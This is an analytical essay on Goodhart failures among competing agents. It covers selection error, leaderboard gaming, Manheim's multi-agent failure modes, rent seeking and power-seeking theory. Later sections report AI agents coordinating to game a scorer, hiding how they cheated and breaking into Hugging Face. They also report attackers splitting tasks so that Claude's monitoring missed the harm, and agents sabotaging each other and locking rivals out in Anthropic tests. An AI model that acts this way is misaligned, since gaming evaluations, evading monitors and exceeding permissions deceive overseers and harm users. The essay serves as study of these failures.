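Selection can also happen in a single step, when somebody keeps the highest scorer among many candidates. Suppose again that M = G + ξ, where G and the error ξ are independent standard normal variables. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of ten standard normal values averages 1.54, so the winner of ten has an average score of 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Half of that is error, as in the earlier account of regressional failure.

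| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winner's score exaggerates its true value by about 1.1 points among ten candidates and 2.3 among a thousand, even though no candidate here has gamed anything. The winner's true value also rises with the number of candidates, so a larger field can benefit someone who only needs a good candidate, but it increases the error of anyone who takes the winning score literally.

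### When extreme scores come from extreme errors

This reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors are extremely rare, so a high score usually combines a fairly large error with a fairly large true value. If the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that enormous errors are much more common, it can produce a high score even without a large G.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works through several cases in which the true value, G, is independent of the error. In two of them, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection raises the average true value to a plateau. If the error follows a power law, the average true value rises at first but then falls back to what it would have been without selection.

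Suppose, for example, that errors follow a power law, with the chance of an error larger than x proportional to x^(−2.5). To reach a score of 10, a candidate with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and a candidate with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10. The better candidate is only 1.3 times as likely to succeed. If the threshold is 100, it is less than 3% more likely to succeed, and selection is almost random. With a standard normal error, by contrast, the better candidate would be about 15,000 times as likely to reach 10.

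Among the candidates who pass the threshold, those with lower true value may have higher scores on average. When a power-law error exceeds a given level, the excess tends to be proportional to that level. A candidate with G = 0 needs a larger error to pass than one with G = 1, so its error tends to exceed the required level by more. Candidates with G = 0 who pass a threshold of 10 have an average score of about 16.7, compared with 16 for those with G = 1. Ranking the finalists by score would then tend to put the worse ones first.

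If the goal also has a heavy tail, and its tail is heavier than that of the errors, the proxy remains excellent at the extremes. Even if the errors have the heavier tail, selection may do harm only when it is very strict. In one numerical example, the average true value started to fall only when selection became stricter than about one candidate in four million. When G was limited to between 0 and 1 and the errors were equally small relative to the spread of G, the fall began at around one in 256. A designer therefore cannot work out how strict selection can safely be from the correlation between score and goal alone.

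As long as the error is independent of the goal, however, selecting by score cannot do worse on average than choosing at random, because a higher true value never makes a candidate less likely to pass. In the heavy-tailed case, stronger selection only loses the benefit that milder selection would have brought. If errors depend on the goal, as when the worst salespeople padded their figures the most, the average true value of those selected can fall below that of the whole population. There is no limit to how far it can fall, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Rivalry could create this dependence if the agents with the least to offer put the most effort into gaming.

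### Private tests on a public leaderboard

AI developers competing on public leaderboards can improve their rank by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested several private versions at once and could choose which to release. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

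To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated a contest in which a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several versions. A developer that tests one version therefore has a reason to test more. If all developers test equally many versions, scores rise but nobody gains much in rank. The paper discloses that several members of the team worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

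LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, first replied on social media that it published only the score of the model a developer released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a developer could still pick the version with the highest score and withdraw the rest. LMArena's longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, puts the gain from repeated testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that the gain disappears as new users vote. LMArena also says that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy it published in March 2024.

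LMArena has good reason to dispute the simulated size of the effect. Singh and colleagues chose the spread of their simulated scores, which determines the gain, and their paper reports the result inconsistently. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena also points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were not evidence of a difference in quality. The complaint about selection still stands, because a developer free to publish either score would publish the higher one. The margins were roughly 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions with independent errors would score about 20 points too high. More votes would reduce the exaggeration, as LMArena says. It promised that if a developer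 had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

New votes remove only the error from having too few voters, not any difference between what these voters prefer and what makes a model useful. Training on users' choices can widen that difference. Singh and colleagues found that adding leaderboard data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still shows that a model can improve on one kind of test without improving much on others.

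Counting private versions can also overstate the advantage, because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions call for the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also examine a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed test questions. In 391 of the 394 cases where one developer's model ranked immediately above another's, the gap was too small to be statistical evidence of a real lead, even if nobody had tested versions in private.

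## How agents break each other's measures

A developer that privately tests many versions of a model can push its rivals down a leaderboard. Agents can also interfere with the measures their rivals use to make decisions, either by changing the conditions those measures depend on or by supplying false information. For example, a shop that bases its prices on a competitor's has a useful guide to the market until the competitor starts basing its prices on the shop's.

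Manheim sorts such cases into five modes: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial optimisation, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. He traces all five to every agent's reliance on a simplified model of the world, which often treats other agents as noise or leaves them out.

Manheim uses poker to illustrate how hard it is to do better. Two-player Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals, and betting multiplies the possibilities by several hundred thousand even in a simplified version of the game. Players also read an opponent's bets as a measure of the opponent's hidden cards. A player who knows this can bluff, which misleads anyone who trusts the bets.

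Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that could do well in some circumstances acts in a way that damages its own outcome because of what other agents do. The definition doesn't require malice or the failure of the whole system. But it leaves out harm to third parties. When a lenient garage passes a polluting car, the garage and the driver both gain, but the people who breathe the exhaust are worse off. Only a wider definition would count their loss as a failure.

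### Crossing a threshold together

*Accidental steering* occurs when several agents change a system and a proxy stops tracking its goal because at least one agent failed to allow for the others. In Manheim's example of overfishing, fishing groups in separate regions see only their local stock. Together they destroy the whole population, though no single group catches enough to do so.

He also gives a simple mathematical version. Each agent i controls one quantity, x_i, and its score is M_i = x_i. All the agents share the same goal:

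G = a + Σx, if Σx ≤ T

G = a − Σx, if Σx > T

Here a is a constant, Σx is the sum of all the agents' quantities, and T is a threshold that none of them can see. The table shows what happens with five agents when T = 10.

| What the agents add | Total | Value of the shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| All five add 2 | 10 | a + 10 |
| Four add 2 and one adds 3 | 11 | a − 11 |
| All five add 3 | 15 | a − 15 |
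| Four add 3 and one adds nothing | 12 | a − 12 |
| Three add 3 and two add nothing | 9 | a + 9 |

When all five agents go from 2 to 3, every score rises by half and the shared goal falls by 25. Each agent's 3 is far below the threshold of 10, but together they add 15. No agent can undo the damage alone, because the total would still be 12 if one stopped completely. Someone who tested a single agent would find that it could safely add up to 10, but wouldn't discover the danger from five agents acting together.

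Agents may also make their combined effect harder to see by spreading out across the system. Manheim points out that it is usually easier and more rewarding to manipulate something no other agent is manipulating. Each agent may therefore work on a different part, where it sees little of what the others are doing.

Because these agents want the same thing, a public running total might be enough to stop them at 10. It would be less effective among competitors, because an agent whose income depended on its own x and that bore little of the shared loss would have reason to keep adding even if it could see the total. Competing fishing fleets are closer to this case, and Manheim expects worse results from them than from agents that collaborate.

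### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In April 2011, the price of a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book by Peter Lawrence, reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. Other retailers selling through Amazon can set their prices with algorithms that follow their competitors' prices (The Register, *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, 2011). The biologist Michael Eisen watched the price climb and worked out the cause (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011).

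Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each listed one new copy. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is an increase of about 27%. At that rate prices double roughly every three days.

When Eisen's laboratory first noticed the listings, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Ten rounds of the calculation from that figure give a result within $100 of the peak price, which is strong evidence that Eisen identified the right rule. The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. A climb from about $135 to the peak would have taken about 51 rounds, or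 about seven weeks at one round a day.

The sellers' motives are less certain, because Eisen had to infer them. He thought profnath wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a tiny margin. His preferred explanation for bordeebook was that it did not own the book. It had far more customer ratings than most sellers, so it could hope to attract a buyer at a higher price, order a copy from someone else and keep the difference.

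Both rules make sense if a rival's price indicates what the book is worth. But each program was basing its price on the other's, so neither price carried any information about buyers. Nobody was gaming a score or trying to cause harm. The sellers mainly hurt themselves, since few people will pay millions for a book when used copies start at $35.54. The case therefore fits Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure well.

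This case fits the threshold model less well, although Manheim cites it in discussing that model. The prices ran away because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, and they did not have to cross any threshold first. Since profnath undercut by 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have had the same effect, though a smaller markup would have taken longer. Neither program had a check to reject an absurd price.

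Commenters on Eisen's post suggested that a buyer could exploit programs that set prices by following other listings. The buyer could post a misleading price, wait for a program to follow it, and buy at a discount. Manheim classes this as input spoofing. The same software produced the accidental spiral without anyone misleading it on purpose.

### Clashes and deliberate interference

*Coordination failure* occurs when agents clash even though their goals are compatible. Typically, each agent has an incomplete model of what the others want. For instance, scientists who would all benefit from one another's research may spend time competing for grants when they could be doing the research. Such patterns can be stable and may be hard to escape, even when the agents share a goal.

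In *adversarial optimisation*, an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model of how others can influence the system. It steers the victim towards cases that the model handles badly, as when a chess program chooses the openings in which its opponent is weakest. In one of Manheim's toy models, the victim tries to pick cases of high true value but sees only a noisy reading of each. The opponent knows which readings are noisiest and selects for those cases.

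The earlier calculation about picking the best of ten candidates gives an idea of the possible damage. Suppose an opponent, without faking any readings, arranges for the victim to choose among ten candidates that are just as good on average but whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The chosen candidate's average score then rises from 2.18 to 4.87, while its average true value falls from 1.09 to 0.49.

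*Input spoofing and filtering* means giving the victim false evidence or hiding true evidence from it. The victim's model fails because it learned from a distorted record. A business can spoof by posting fake reviews of itself, or filter by discouraging unhappy customers from posting real ones. Suppose that 60 customers would give a restaurant five stars and 40 would give it one, for an average of 3.4. If half of the unhappy customers stay silent, the average rises to 4.0. Checking for fake reviews would not reveal this distortion, because every posted review is genuine.

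*Goal co-option* occurs when an opponent controls the computer system that the victim runs on or relies on. The opponent can then change the victim's reward, data or output, while the victim continues to act as if the system were sound. In one known attack on a type of classifier, altering a limited number of training labels can make the classifier much less accurate. Manheim observes that an insecure computer is a tempting target because breaking into it may take much less effort than fooling the agent by other means.

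### Are the modes complete and exclusive?

Manheim calls his list "conceptually complete", but he attaches three limits that make the claim fairly modest. First, the list mostly covers an attacker and a victim, or several individually harmless agents that do damage together, so it leaves out indirect manipulation and groups that coordinate to manipulate a system. Second, it omits other faults that can make a failure worse. For example, a crime-prediction system may send more police to a district and then count the extra crime they find there as confirmation of its prediction. Third, it excludes failures that do not directly involve optimising a metric, such as bias learned from training data.

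The modes overlap, and he does not claim that they are mutually exclusive. He uses overfishing as his example of accidental steering, yet he discusses the overuse of public goods under coordination failure. Financial manipulation also appears under two headings. A trader who makes real trades to start a price movement is using adversarial optimisation, whereas one who posts orders and quickly cancels them is spoofing. The distinction matters legally because this kind of spoofing is illegal, but a victim who reacts to the false movement may lose the same amount either way.

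Manheim had been more doubtful in an earlier version of the list, posted on a forum as *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*. He hoped the list was exhaustive and free of overlaps, but wrote that he was "not sure either is true". In the post, goal co-option includes manipulating variables that are missing from the victim's model, but the later paper restricts it to control over a system the victim depends on. Exploiting a quirk in the victim's goal therefore counts as goal co-option in the post and adversarial optimisation in the paper. The definition of accidental steering also changed, from one agent disturbing another's system to several agents disturbing a system together.

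The two rivals who shared a prize in the earlier worked example are harder to classify. Each gained by gaming the measure, whatever the other did, yet both ended up worse off than if neither had. On a strict reading of Manheim's definition, this is not a failure, because each agent's own behaviour improved its outcome. On a looser reading, it would count as a coordination failure. But both agents understood their situation perfectly, which conflicts with Manheim's view that all five modes come from models that do not fully account for other agents. These two need different payoffs or a way to hold each other to an agreement, because a better model would not help them.

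The list is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a theory of why competition goes wrong. A designer can ask whether several agents' effects might add up, whether an opponent could choose the cases, and who can alter the data or the scorer.

### Gaming that spreads by imitation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because the agents had coordinated with one another, the incident belongs to a category that Manheim's list explicitly excludes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They did the work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

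OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks often looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

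OpenAI used the score as a proxy for what the agents could do, but the agents treated a passing score as the goal. Within hours they had worked out which answers the scorer would accept. They then spent days working on ways to hide how they had obtained those answers, because they believed the scorer would check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers.

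These agents cooperated and were not competing for a prize or other resource. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, sometimes after other agents pressured them. An agent in a contest would have little reason to do this for its rivals. The incident shows how gaming can spread from one agent to another, but it is not evidence about the effects of rivalry.

Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, puts more emphasis on agents following their peers'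 example. Agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already attacking, and Anderson argues that this seems to have spread the behaviour through the group.

In the selection described earlier, a strategy spreads because it earns higher scores. Here, agents imitated a strategy before anyone knew whether it would do so. By 13 July, the last day the investigation covered, Wijk and colleagues had seen no general method of fooling the scorer succeed, and a large share of the agents had stopped running the day before. But the agents could see that others were taking part and gaining access. Participation climbed steeply from about 20% after one agent reported a successful intrusion and another confirmed it.

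It is unclear how much the agents influenced one another by example. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The 90% figure therefore describes agents that were probably already inclined to misbehave, and it should not be applied to the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. Wijk and colleagues had so much material to read that they had to delegate much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

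According to Anderson, OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as subordinates under a coordinating agent. If so, agents with different training might be less ready to follow a group.

Anderson concludes more broadly that a group of agents may lack safety properties that each of its members has. He cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Anthropic's model Claude. The hackers had Claude split the work into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not recognise the harm in the individual tasks. The problem resembles the threshold model, in which every contribution is acceptable by itself but the total is not. A check on individual agents is only a proxy for the safety of the group, and an attacker who knows how the check works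 can divide the task so that each part passes.

Anderson expects different problems if developers reward agents for how much each appears to contribute to a shared task. An agent could then gain by claiming credit for others' work, or by hiding its own so that nobody else could claim it. This prediction is about future training methods, and the Hugging Face agents, which shared their discoveries freely, do not test it.

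## Capturing resources instead of using them

Agents compete for the means to do their work as well as for rewards. A laboratory needs time on a machine, a farm needs water, and a program needs room on a server. These things matter only for what they help to produce. But an agent can put so much into getting them, or keeping others from getting them, that it has little left for producing anything.

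### Three reasons to take more

Sometimes the designer rewards acquisition. If a company pays managers by the size of their departments, the departments will grow, and some of the new staff will have nothing useful to do. Headcount is then an ordinary bad proxy for output, and the company can fix the problem by changing how it pays managers.

An agent may also acquire resources that nobody rewards it for holding, because they would help with almost anything it might be trying to do. Money, for example, is useful to a charity, an oil company and a political party. The tendency of agents with different final goals to want the same means is called *instrumental convergence*. Giving such an agent another goal may do little to change this behavior, because more money would probably help with the new goal too.

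An agent may also take a resource only to deny it to rivals. A supermarket might lease a site it never intends to build on, to keep competitors from opening there. It sells nothing at the empty site, but in a contest an agent gains when a rival loses. Suppose n agents with equal scores share a prize in proportion to those scores, as in the earlier example. Removing a point from one rival's score is then worth 1/(n − 1) as much to an agent as adding a point to its own. The two are worth the same when there is only one rival, but with nine rivals, removing a point is worth a ninth as much as adding one, because the other eight share the benefit. Denial should therefore be most tempting when rivals are few, or when one move shuts them all out.

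Agents with these different motives can look alike while they are still acquiring resources, but they behave differently when circumstances change. If the competitor leaves town, the supermarket has no reason to keep paying for an empty site, whereas the manager will keep hiring. An agent that gathers money for some other goal will eventually want to spend it on that goal.

### Why different goals favour the same means

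The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument for instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot built to play chess. More computing power would let the robot examine more moves, and it cannot win games while switched off. He argued that, without special precautions, a capable enough robot would therefore try to acquire resources and resist being turned off, even though its designers only wanted it to play chess well.

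Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors. Door A leads to one final state, and door B leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three others. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. In 18 of these, or three quarters, the largest reward lies behind door B, so door B is the best choice.

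Their measure of power is roughly the value an agent can expect to achieve from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the four rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best reachable reward averages 0.75 behind door B and 0.5 behind door A. Being switched off resembles door A, since it leaves the agent with one outcome.

The theorems assume an agent that chooses optimally in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. The world must also have a symmetry in which the options that follow one choice include a copy of those that follow the other. Some results also assume that the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimal choice and found similar tendencies in any decision procedure that could easily be redirected to other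 goals.

"Most reward functions" means most of the possible ones, but designers do not pick reward functions at random. An engineer who wants an agent to choose door A can reward it for doing so. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect power-seeking from an agent whose goal nobody chose carefully, but they are much less informative about any particular trained system.

An agent with no rivals can leave a resource where it is until it needs it, but an agent with competitors may find it gone. Competition therefore gives agents a reason to take resources early and in larger amounts than their work requires. But rivals can also retaliate, and an agent that starts a fight over a resource may end up with fewer options than before. Whether competition strengthens the tendency to capture resources depends on which of these effects is larger.

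### Bidding against an ally

Agents can waste resources on acquisition even if they want the same thing. In one of Manheim's models of coordination failure, each agent i has limited funds and bids an amount c_i for part of a fixed resource. Its share is

R_i = c_i/Σc

where Σc is the sum of all the bids. It uses whatever money remains to exploit its share, and every agent's goal is the total value that all of them produce. Capturing the resource is zero-sum, since one agent's larger share is another's smaller one, but exploiting it can benefit everybody.

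Suppose two laboratories are looking for the same cure and need the same machine. Each has $12,000 and bids for time on it. A laboratory's output is the money it spends on experiments multiplied by its share of the machine's time. If each bids $1,000, each gets half the time and has $11,000 left for experiments, so their joint output is 11,000. If each bids $4,000, each still gets half the time, but joint output falls to 8,000.

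If each laboratory looks only at its own output and takes the other's bid as given, both bid $4,000. With ten laboratories, the same reasoning leads each to bid about $5,700, so nearly half the money goes on dividing up the machine and joint output is about 6,300.

A laboratory that knew the other shared its goal would bid less. When the bids are equal, cutting one by a dollar moves a little machine time to the other laboratory, which uses it just as well, and frees a dollar for experiments, so joint output rises by half a unit. The waste therefore occurs only if the laboratories don't realise that they want the same thing, or don't act on it. Manheim does say that neither side anticipates the conflict. But he also presents a second version, in which all the agents have identical rewards, and concludes that a lack of coordination still leads to overspending. In this example, at least, that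 would happen only if the laboratories misunderstood each other.

Contention over a resource is harder to avoid when agents rank its uses differently, even if they all gain something from every use, because each has a reason to bid for control of the allocation. Differences in ability add another risk, because a less capable agent may outbid a more capable one and then use the resource badly, which harms its own goal as well.

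The size of the loss also depends on whether the laboratories bid with money or time. If they pay the machine's owner, the owner can still spend the money. Time spent competing for grants, as in Manheim's earlier example, is lost to everyone, and he suggests that the result is sometimes a net loss.

### When the rivals want the prize for themselves

The American economist Gordon Tullock studied the selfish version of this problem in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Rent seeking means spending effort to capture wealth that already exists, as when companies lobby for a licence that the government will give to only one of them. Let the licence be worth V. Company i spends x_i, and its chance of winning is its share of the total spending, S. No one gets its money back. Its expected payoff is

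V × x_i/S − x_i

Another dollar of spending raises a company's expected winnings by the marginal stake from the earlier contest, which is V(n − 1)/(n²x) when n equal companies each spend x. Each keeps spending until that gain equals the dollar it costs, which gives

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Together they spend V(n − 1)/n, and each can expect to come out ahead by V/n².

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain |
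|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |

Two rivals together waste half the prize's value competing for it, and ten waste 90%. Each of the ten spends less than each of the two did, much as a larger field reduced gaming in the earlier fixed-prize contest, where agents divided their effort. An observer who watched a single company would think that competition had made it more restrained, even though the companies' combined spending had risen.

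The formula assumes that the companies are equally good at lobbying, value the licence equally and care only about average winnings. It also counts all lobbying as waste, which may overstate the loss if officials learn something from it.

Tullock's companies understand one another perfectly, and each still does best by spending. Telling them how much they waste would not help, because a company that cut its budget alone would lose more often. Manheim's agents have compatible goals, so information could save them much of the money. The laboratories also limit their bids because the machine is worthless to a laboratory with no money left for experiments, whereas Tullock's prize keeps its full value however much the winner has spent. With ten bidders, the laboratories use up 47% of their funds in the contest, while the companies use up 90% of the prize.

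### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Bids for computing resources are often nearly free. In Tullock's contest, n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and if a bid costs k, each rival makes V(n − 1)/(n²k) bids. Cutting the cost to a hundredth therefore multiplies the number of bids by a hundred.

The Anthropic Frontier Red Team report *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test in which AI agents competed in roughly this way. The agents had to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They quickly set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

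No agent had to do anything very extreme to produce that total. If every contact counted as a request, ten such programs would reach 2.4 million in a little over two hours. The requests also used up the bandwidth that the agents were competing for. Neither Manheim's model nor Tullock's includes this effect, because the resource in both stays the same size however hard the agents compete for it.

Anthropic attributes the flood mainly to similarity. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so a polling rate that looks sensible to one agent will look sensible to all of them. In another of its tests, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code the same name. Similarity probably made the flood more sudden, but rivalry could also have produced it among agents running different models, because each would still have had a reason to poll more often than the others.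 Running the test with a mixture of models would help separate the two explanations.

The figures come from one run, and Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had asked less often. The ratio of requests to jobs is therefore good evidence that the agents wasted requests, but it doesn't measure how much useful work they lost.

Agents with a common aim also got in one another's way. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game together. In groups of 80, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but completed few of them, and agents often abandoned changes that conflicted. This resembles Manheim's contention among allies, except that the agents lost work rather than money. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to files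 it had written. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes. Dividing up a resource can stop agents from fighting over it, but they lose the work they could have done together.

### Three incompatible orders

In one test, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders. Each copy worked on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and had to translate the same Python program on a fourth machine, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

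Every model tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing its work. The agents protected their own changes and sabotaged other agents' changes. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised some of their software as harmless or as another agent's. Much of this was denial in the sense described earlier, because locking out a rival doesn't translate any code.

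One Mythos Preview agent considered taking away the others' administrator rights. It noted that this could harm real colleagues, but weighed that harm against an endless struggle that would leave the server unusable.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one refused to continue, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

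In many of the truces, agents left written apologies, removed their hostile software, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some of its runs, as in some with Mythos Preview, an agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs the same as those in which the agents talked first. The share of truces is a rather weak proxy for good conduct because it records how a conflict ended, not what the agents did beforehand. Anthropic says that the Mythos models often locked others out before resolving the conflict, and that more capable models can resort to force more quickly.

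Some truces also had a winner. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament, comparing the program's performance in each language and keeping the best version. In one case the agent assigned to Rust expected Rust to win on the measures it had in mind. It reasoned that the proposal was "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to look as if it was picking a metric to suit itself. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' orders. This is a mild example of Manheim's warning that agents can exploit the mechanisms meant to coordinate them. The Rust agent had helped choose what the score would measure, so it did not need to inflate its score.

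*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, objects that two of the three users lost what they had asked for. They did, but only one language could replace Python on that server, so at least two users would have lost under any settlement. The tournament took the decision about who should lose away from the users. They might have cared less about speed than about having a program their own staff could maintain. In the truces where agents stopped and asked for a human, they left that decision to people.

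### A bad goal, a missing rule or poor judgement

The agents sabotaged one another while following orders that happened to conflict. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* calls them "paranoid", which is only half right. Other agents really were undoing each agent's work, but the agents were wrong about one another's motives.

None of the three orders was a bad instruction by itself. A user who asks for a program in Rust has described the goal reasonably well, and the problem appeared only when two other users wanted something else on the same server. But each order was misspecified, as almost every short instruction is, in that it left a good deal unsaid. Anthropic's comparison is a request to buy shoes, which any sensible buyer would understand to include limits on size and price. Similarly, a user who wants a program translated presumably doesn't want the software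 to attack colleagues' accounts.

The experimenters had given every agent administrator rights on the shared machine, and *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the lockouts happened because the agents had those rights. Without them, the agents could not have disabled one another's accounts, but they could still have overwritten one another's work. Tighter permissions would therefore have made the fight less damaging without removing its cause.

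Judgement about other agents best explains why the models differed. They all had the same orders and the same rights, yet Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce while the older models usually did not. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they failed to consider what the others were trying to do. It also suggests that agents must be willing to stop and defer to a human when instructions are ambiguous. Both suggestions are plausible, but the outcomes alone cannot show whether these factors or other differences between the models were responsible. Better judgement also did not prevent the conflict from starting, since even Mythos 5 began with sabotage.

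The most useful further test would be to change one condition at a time, by telling the agents about one another, taking away their administrator rights, or instructing them to stop when orders conflict. Anthropic doesn't report any such comparison, so we know that the models handled the conflict differently, but not how much of the sabotage a single sentence in the instructions would have prevented.

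Agents with three different final goals adopted the same means, securing their own access and removing everyone else's. This fits Omohundro's argument about instrumental convergence only loosely, because control of this particular server was part of the job, and the agents were not gathering resources that would serve almost any purpose. Some Mythos agents also handed the server over after locking the others out, which an agent that cared only about finishing its translation would have had no reason to do.

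The results also don't measure how often such fights happen in ordinary use. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in a real deployment inspired the test, but the conflict was deliberate and all the agents were Claude models. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba with simulated users in more everyday situations, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some made unsupported claims about other people, although the problems varied considerably between models and environments.

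The remedies also varied, which suggests that the causes did. Agents that shared a budget did better with a designated leader and clearly stated priorities, so they had probably struggled partly because nobody had told them whose wishes came first. In the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues prevented agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, which rescued more of the failed orders than rerunning them did. Those agents already had the information they needed about the others but had acted without reading it.

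## Winning customers, votes and attention by misleading them

In many contests, an audience decides who gets the resource. Customers choose where to spend their money, voters choose whom to elect, and readers choose what to like or share. The audience's choice is a proxy for the goal, which is that people end up with a product that suits them, a capable representative or an accurate account of the news.

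The proxy and the goal overlap, because people try to choose well and a clear description of a good product is persuasive. They diverge when people can't check what they read. Suppose two sellers offer identical headphones with a 15-hour battery, and each wins half the customers. One of them starts claiming 25 hours, which would win it 60% of customers if everyone believed it. If a share d of customers look up the true figure and buy from the honest seller, the dishonest seller wins a share of 0.6(1 − d). The false claim therefore gains it customers as long as fewer than one in six check. A program that learns from sales would adopt the false claim as readily as a clearer description, because both increase sales.

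### Training models on an audience's choices

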